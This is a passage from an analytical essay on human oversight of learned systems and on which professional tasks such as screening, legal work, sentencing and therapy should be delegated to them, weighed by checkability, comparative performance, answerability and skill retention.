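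The idea of a moral crumple zone can also be used to excuse too much. Blame is fairer the more control a person had over whether they could find the error. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had the authority and training to check an AI-written brief, so it seems fair to hold that lawyer responsible for filing it unverified. It seems less fair to blame the clerk, who has only 2.4 minutes per case and did not choose the quota.

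### Incentives and liability

Defenders of oversight rules can argue that an oversight duty gives companies a reason to build systems that people can check. Article 14 supports this argument because it requires providers to design for oversight before anyone uses the system. Many of the experiments that Green cites tested people with tools not designed for checking, so better tools might produce better results. Green accepts that some improvement is likely and suggests research on how to get people to form their own view before seeing the algorithm's.

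Whether the incentive works depends partly on how regulators judge compliance. If they accept a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias as sufficient, providers have little reason to do the harder work of linking each recommendation to its evidence.

A person harmed by a wrong decision needs someone to claim against, and a machine learning system can't pay compensation or lose a licence. This is a good reason to make some person or organisation liable, but it doesn't show that the reviewer should be the one.

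Suppose a clerk costs the benefits office €200 a day and each uncorrected error does €500 of harm to an applicant. A clerk who reads whole files catches eight of the ten daily errors, a rushed clerk catches two, and neither overrules a correct recommendation.

| Daily cost | One rushed clerk | Five clerks reading whole files | Two clerks with payslips on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | €200 | €1,000 | €400 |
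| Harm from remaining errors | €4,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Total | €4,200 | €2,000 | €1,400 |

If the office has to compensate applicants, employing five clerks costs it much less than employing one. It would also pay up to €600 a day for software that displays the payslips, which gives the provider a reason to develop it. If the office can blame the clerk and pay nothing, employing one clerk costs the least, and the software has no financial value to the office. Disciplining the clerk would not increase the time available for each case.

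The law can hold organisations liable. Employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence, and the EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, manufacturers can be liable for injuries caused by defects even if the victim can't prove negligence. The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, so a patient might be able to claim compensation, but someone who wrongly loses a benefit payment probably could not.

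Making individuals responsible has a mixed record. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people who learned they were responsible for the decision checked the system about as much as the control group. Lawyers have kept filing invented cases even though they have had a clear duty to verify citations all along. But their use of AI has presumably grown, and nobody knows how many more false citations they would have filed without the duty.

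## Which professional tasks learned systems should be used for

Oversight rules mostly cover how people must supervise a learned system after an organisation has chosen to use it. Whether the system should be used for a task at all is a separate question, which people judge by four main criteria: whether anyone can catch the system's errors, whether it does better than the people available, whether a person must be accountable for the decision, and whether professionals will keep the skill they need to review the work.

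### Checkability

The argument from checkability runs as follows:

1. Every learned system makes some errors.
2. An error can harm a patient or client unless someone catches it in time.
3. Professionals should not expose people to errors that nobody can catch at an acceptable cost.
4. Therefore, professionals should use a learned system only for tasks where someone can catch its errors at an acceptable cost.

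The blog post *Trusting AI* gives a looser, popular version of this advice, recommending that people trust AI where they can inspect its work before relying on it or can easily recover from a mistake. Asking a chatbot to pick a good-value bottle from a photographed wine list meets both conditions, but letting it invest a whole pension unsupervised meets neither, because the owner would discover an error too late.

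In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A student who could not have solved an equation can still substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides agree. But deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes a growing population takes nearly as much knowledge as building the model. Osano concludes that people can safely delegate only what they can verify independently. On this view the limit differs from person to person, so an experienced accountant may delegate a tax return that a trainee should not.

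How long a check can reasonably take depends on the time saved, as in the delegation model, and on the harm an error would do. A long check may be pointless for a routine memo but well worth doing for a drug dose that could kill someone.

The main objection to the rule is that it bars systems that do better than people on tasks nobody can check case by case. Suppose doctors wrongly send home 12 of every 100 patients who are about to become seriously ill, a system would send home six, and nobody can tell at the time which patients these are. A hospital that follows the rule leaves six more of every 100 such patients at risk, even though nobody can catch the doctors' errors either.

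Sánchez describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for retinal damage without a specialist rereading the images. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with retinal damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A clinic with no specialist could not use the system if a specialist had to check each image.

A defender of checkability can reply that researchers did check this system, using patients whose condition they knew. That seems right, but it means giving up the original rule, because the clinic now relies on a measured error rate instead of catching individual errors. The argument from comparative performance supports doing exactly that.

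Where nobody has measured a system's error rate, whether people can check its output is still a sensible default test for using it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

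### Comparative performance

The comparative argument starts from the fact that people make errors too:

1. If a learned system does not do a task, a person will do it or nobody will, and either can also lead to harm.
2. Patients and clients are better off with whichever option does the least harm on average.
3. Tests on similar cases can show which option that is.
4. Therefore, an organisation should use a learned system where its tested error rate, weighted by harm, is lower than that of the people available.

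If a doctor and a system each assess the same 1,000 patients, which of them does better can depend on whether a missed disease counts as 20 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Missed diseases | False alarms | Total harm if a miss counts 20 | Total harm if a miss counts 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5 | 60 | 160 | 310 |
| System | 3 | 120 | 180 | 270 |

The system makes almost twice as many errors, but it does less harm if a missed disease is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. No test can establish whether it is, so someone has to choose how much worse to count a missed disease, and the company selling the system has an interest in that choice.

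A learned system should be compared with the people available to do the task, who may be much worse than the best specialists, or with no one if nobody is available. *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that organisations will often use AI that is no more accurate than people because it has an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. This prediction is plausible, but such an advantage justifies using the system only if it benefits the people affected. A patient may be better off with a mediocre answer today than a good one in four months, but gains nothing from a mediocre answer if its only advantage is a smaller wage bill.

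The best-known evidence for the argument is older than modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, for outcomes such as students' performance at college and whether prisoners on parole would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Daniel Kahneman describes a typical study in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes and reading school records, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons and found that the experts did clearly better in only eight.

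Formulas tend to outperform experts partly because they always give the same answer to the same facts, whereas experts' judgements vary even when the facts don't. Meehl saw that this consistency can also be a weakness. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the equation. However, experts find such exceptions too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that experts who could overrule a formula generally did worse than the formula alone.

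Meehl's evidence supports tested prediction tools much better than it supports language models in general. His formulas used a few fixed inputs to predict outcomes that researchers could later check. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and much of what it writes for professionals isn't a prediction that anyone could score.

### Breast screening as a test case

Breast screening nearly meets the argument's conditions, because the same task is repeated many thousands of times and later diagnoses reveal many of the errors. The Swedish MASAI trial, mentioned earlier for its higher detection rate, reported its main result in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists, instead of the usual two, and marked suspicious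 areas for them.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds. AI-supported screening met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was that it could not plausibly raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) treats the 12% as a real reduction, which goes further than the trial can support. The radiologist also notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

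MASAI compared two ways of organising radiologists, so it supports using AI with radiologists but provides no direct evidence about using it without them. EDITH, a larger British trial that began inviting women in November 2026, has the same limit because staff will still make all the clinical decisions. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. Two specialists now read every examination, and the trial tests whether one would be enough for most.

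EDITH also varies when the AI is used. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes three groups. One gets ordinary screening. In another, the AI looks for missed cancers after a specialist has read the images. In the last, the AI goes first and rates how likely cancer is. The results should help to show whether specialists do better when they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's output. The small study of veterinary radiologists was inconclusive on this question.

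### Drift, repeated errors and missing outcomes

A system that passed a test last year may fail now because conditions have changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system tested on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, counting those that appeared over 39 months of follow-up, while the first human reader detected 43.7%. The system also raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it on live examinations at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset the threshold for calling an image suspicious because the new data differed from the old.

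Performance also varies from place to place. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, puts the average at 0.89, but estimates that a new screening programme could get a value between 0.73 and 0.96. Neither the year nor the design of the studies explains the spread. The review concludes that each programme must test a system on its own patients and keep monitoring it, and that the evidence does not support replacing radiologists altogether.

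Testing and monitoring resolve this objection where outcomes are known reasonably soon, but the comparison should include their cost. A clinic that can't afford to monitor a system can't assume that an error rate measured elsewhere applies to its own use.

Another objection is that a learned system can repeat the same error for every user. Suppose 100 patients have an unusual form of a disease, and any one doctor recognises it 70% of the time. The first doctor misses 30 of them, and an independent second opinion would find 21 of those. A system that has never learned this form may miss all 100, and a second hospital using the same system would miss them too. The system could still make fewer errors overall than the doctors, but if every hospital relied on it, these patients could not get a correct diagnosis by seeking a second opinion.

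A repeated error is usually said to be easier to correct, since a developer can fix one program sooner than anyone can retrain thousands of doctors, but someone must find the error first. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because hospitals spend less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the algorithm overlooked many Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The fix was simple, but researchers needed the records of 49,618 patients to find the problem, which an individual doctor had no way to see.

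The most serious difficulty is that many professional judgements, such as advice to settle a lawsuit, have no measurable outcome. The comparative argument can't settle whether to use a system for these, because nobody knows the error rate of the system or the professional. A panel of experts could compare a system's advice with a lawyer's without knowing which was which. That would be worth doing, but it would only show which advice experts prefer, and they can prefer well-written advice that is wrong. The successes Meehl recorded all come from tasks where someone eventually learned the answer, so it would be a mistake to extend them to tasks where nobody does.

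### A person and a system together

Many organisations hope to avoid choosing between a person and a system by having them work together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this approach in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the system alone, and the two together.

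The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with a system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Someone who cared only about measured performance should, on average, have used only the better one.

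The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the system, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's alone (*g* = −0.54).

| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

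Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the system. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, would overrule the system at the wrong times. This hypothesis is consistent with what Meehl and his colleagues found about experts and formulas.

If this finding is right, a human check can do harm where a system is clearly better than its reviewer. Choosing tasks by how easily people can check the output can then lead to the opposite recommendation from choosing them by whether the system outperforms people. However, most of these experiments measured average performance, which usually counts every error the same. A reviewer who spoils several good answers but stops one disaster may still be worth having. In over 95% of the human-system combinations, the person made the final decision after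 seeing the system's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the system in advance.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers up to 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Splitting the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons.

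Two separate sets of studies agree, which is fairly strong evidence that the problem has persisted with newer technology. But the second set has its own weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The work is also still a preprint.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants had explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants had both explanations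 and feedback, the combination seemed to do better (*g* = 0.3), although that estimate is based on 24 results and is compatible with no effect. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

The finding is more useful to some professionals than to others. A radiologist could practise on old images with known diagnoses and learn when the system tends to be wrong. A lawyer who advises on settlements would seldom find out whether the system was wrong, so the same training is hard to provide.

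### Answerability

So far the question has been how to get fewer or less harmful errors. Some people think certain decisions should stay with a person even if a system would make them more accurately:

1. Some decisions take away something important, such as a person's liberty or job, or belong to a relationship in which one person has to attend to another.
2. The person affected is owed a decision from someone who can give the real reasons for it, reconsider it and be held to account.
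3. A learned system can produce reasons as text, but it cannot take responsibility for them.
4. Therefore, people should make these decisions.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early version of this argument. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some things, whether or not they can. He recalled that the computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because even a computer that knew everything a judge knows should not pass sentence.

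Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that present systems lack judgement, which requires a commitment to getting the world right and caring about what is at stake. Smith calls what they do "reckoning", meaning calculation that can be extremely powerful. His argument could in principle stop applying if someone built a system with that commitment, but Weizenbaum's would still apply, at least where the person affected is owed the attention of another human being.

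A dismissal illustrates the practical side of the argument. Suppose software recommends firing a warehouse worker because her output fell by 30% in March. She knows that her manager moved her to a slower line that month. A manager who has to defend the decision can listen to her, check the rota and change his mind. Software that never received the rota can't take the move into account. In September 2026, California banned dismissals decided by AI alone. Such a ban gives the worker someone to argue with, but, like the European limits on automated decisions, it achieves little if the manager approves whatever the software recommends.

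The strongest argument against requiring human decisions is that human deciders are inconsistent and seldom held accountable. *Noise* describes a 1974 study in which 50 American judges proposed sentences for the same set of cases. For one heroin dealer, the sentences ranged from one year to ten. It is hard to see how a prisoner benefits from having a human decide his case if the choice of judge adds nine years to his sentence. The reasons that judges and managers give may also be tidier than their actual reasons, and most people who lose a job or a benefit never get a real hearing.

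Defenders of human judges can answer that poor accountability is a reason to improve it, and that a system that consistently applies a wrong policy is no fairer to the people it wrongs. A published policy can also make judges more consistent while still leaving them to explain any departure from it. These are good answers, but they don't settle how much extra error the affected person should have to bear so that someone can be held accountable for the decision. Many defendants would probably prefer a judge if the system were only slightly more accurate, but if it halved the number of people wrongly imprisoned, insisting on a judge would look much more like letting other people suffer for a principle.

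Holding someone to account is getting harder in medicine too. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. Sánchez also reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

### Skill

The last argument concerns what happens to reviewers over the years:

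1. Reviewing a task well takes much of the skill needed to do it.
2. People lose that skill, or never acquire it, if they stop doing the task.
3. Safe use of a learned system depends on people who can review its work and take over when it fails.
4. Therefore, professionals should not hand over so much of a task that too few of them can still do it.

In the most frequently cited study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, or precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. If the doctors had become that much worse, then in about one patient in 17 they would have missed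 adenomas that they would previously have found.

Critics doubt that the figures show a loss of skill. Sánchez points out that nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the season, a general trend or a change in the kinds of patients could explain the drop. If the centres tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies almost doubled after the centres introduced the AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline. But three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate through lack of practice, especially as they were still doing many colonoscopies unaided, and they may instead have grown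 used to waiting for the software to point out adenomas.

There is better evidence that beginners who rely on these systems fail to learn. Osano describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students practising mathematics. Those with unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor did better than other students during practice but worse in a later exam without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints but withheld answers did not lower exam results. This was one short study of schoolchildren, but unlike the colonoscopy study, it had a proper comparison group.

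People who find the argument alarmist usually point out that many adults can no longer do long division, which hardly matters because they nearly always have a calculator. Osano replies that schools taught the basics first, and that a calculator is reliable at arithmetic and useless for anything else. A language model will attempt every part of a problem and does not reliably indicate when a part is beyond its ability. This reply is adequate for current models, but it would be weaker for a system whose reliability people had established as thoroughly as a calculator's.

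The argument also depends on the premise that reviewing work takes much of the skill needed to do it, which is false for tasks whose results can be verified with a limited check. An accountant who has forgotten how to solve an equation can still test the solution. The argument is strongest for work such as reading scans or assessing a legal case, where no such check exists.

Even there, professionals should keep practising rather than give up the system. If a screening service kept 500 women a year on the old method so that radiologists could practise reading without AI, it would find 0.7 fewer cancers a year at the detection rates in the Swedish trial, or about two fewer every three years. Radiologists could avoid that harm by practising on old images, and they would learn at once whether they were right. Trainees need more than this because they have no skill to preserve yet. Osano advises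 them to do each kind of work themselves before delegating it.

### Seven tasks

The four arguments apply to particular uses of a system, so the table specifies one use for each task. "Open" means that the evidence does not yet show whether that use meets the argument's condition.

| Task and use | Checkability | Comparative performance | Answerability | Skill | Stakes and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
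| Tested code: the system writes it and a programmer reviews it | Yes, for behaviour that the tests cover | Yes, if it matches the team's own error rate | Yes | Yes, if programmers still write some code | Vary widely; easy to undo before release |
| Clinical notes: the system drafts them | Partly; reviewers miss many omissions | Open; doctors' own notes have errors too | Yes, if the doctor answers for the note | Mostly yes | Can be high; correctable until someone acts on the note |
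| Screening mammograms: the system replaces one of two radiologists | Partly; a radiologist can inspect a marked spot | Yes, on the Swedish evidence, after local testing | Yes, since a radiologist still decides | Yes, with regular unaided practice | High; a late diagnosis may be irreversible |
| Legal research: the system finds and summarises cases | Yes for the cases it cites, no for those it overlooks | Open | Yes, if the lawyer answers for the result | Yes for experienced lawyers, doubtful for trainees | Can be high; easy to correct before filing |
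| Settlement advice: the system drafts a recommendation | No, apart from facts and arithmetic | Open, for lack of outcomes | Only if the lawyer can defend the reasons as their own | Doubtful | High; a signed settlement is hard to undo |
| Sentencing: the system sets the sentence | No | Open, for lack of a standard | No | No | Very high; nobody can give back years in prison |
| Psychotherapy: the system acts as the therapist | Partly; a clinician can read transcripts afterwards | Open; depends on what other care exists | No, on Weizenbaum's view | Doubtful | High for patients in crisis |

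Tested code is the clearest case in which all the arguments support using a learned system, provided that the tests cover what matters. Legal research is also acceptable under these arguments if a lawyer opens every cited case and searches separately for authorities the system missed. None of the arguments supports letting a system set prison sentences. Even a reader who rejects answerability would have no way to check a sentence and no agreed measure for comparing the system with a judge. One could measure how well the system predicts reoffending, but a just sentence also depends on how serious the crime was.

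High stakes make an uncaught error worse, but they also make it worse to withhold a system that would prevent more errors than it causes. If AI-supported screening does find cancers earlier, a service that waits for ten more years of evidence also harms patients. When the stakes are high, it seems reasonable to require more evidence both for using a system and for withholding it, including evidence about the people it would replace or assist.

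Reversibility helps only if someone notices the error. A company can refund a late fee that it charged a day too soon, but only if the company or the customer finds the mistake. A hospital can correct a clinic note in a minute, but an omission may go unnoticed for years. A client who settles a case on bad advice can seldom undo the agreement and will probably never learn that it was a mistake.

The arguments all support replacing one of the two radiologists who read a mammogram, but they lead to different conclusions about replacing both. Someone persuaded by comparative performance should accept a system working alone if a good trial showed that it did less harm. Someone who insists on checkability would object that nobody would be looking for the cancers it missed. Those concerned about the loss of skills would add that after ten years there might be too few radiologists left to find out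 whether the system had got worse. The disagreement is theoretical because no such trial exists, but a successful result from EDITH would make it more pressing.

If tasks are judged by how easily people can check for errors, the omissions that reviewers miss count heavily against machine-drafted clinical notes. But clinicians' own notes have gaps too, and a doctor who isn't typing may listen better. Someone who accepts the comparative argument would allow a machine scribe if its notes, after review, were more complete than those clinicians write themselves. Few people have made this comparison.

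For settlement advice, changing how the lawyer uses the system matters more than choosing between the four arguments. If the system drafts the recommendation, the lawyer may approve persuasive reasoning that they couldn't have produced or tested. If the lawyer first writes down an estimate and the system then lists considerations they may have overlooked, the lawyer can look into each one, keeps practising the judgement, and can explain the advice to the client. This approach saves less time but is consistent with all four arguments.

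The comparative argument and Weizenbaum's view conflict most sharply over psychotherapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in a trial, adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders who used a chatbot called Therabot improved more than similar people on a waiting list. If the result holds up, the comparative argument supports offering the chatbot to people who would otherwise get no treatment, with a way to reach a person in an emergency. It doesn't yet support choosing the chatbot over a therapist, because the trial did not compare them. Weizenbaum would object even if the chatbot did better than a therapist, because he thought a patient needs to be understood by another person, though a patient who has waited eight months for an appointment might reasonably disagree with him.
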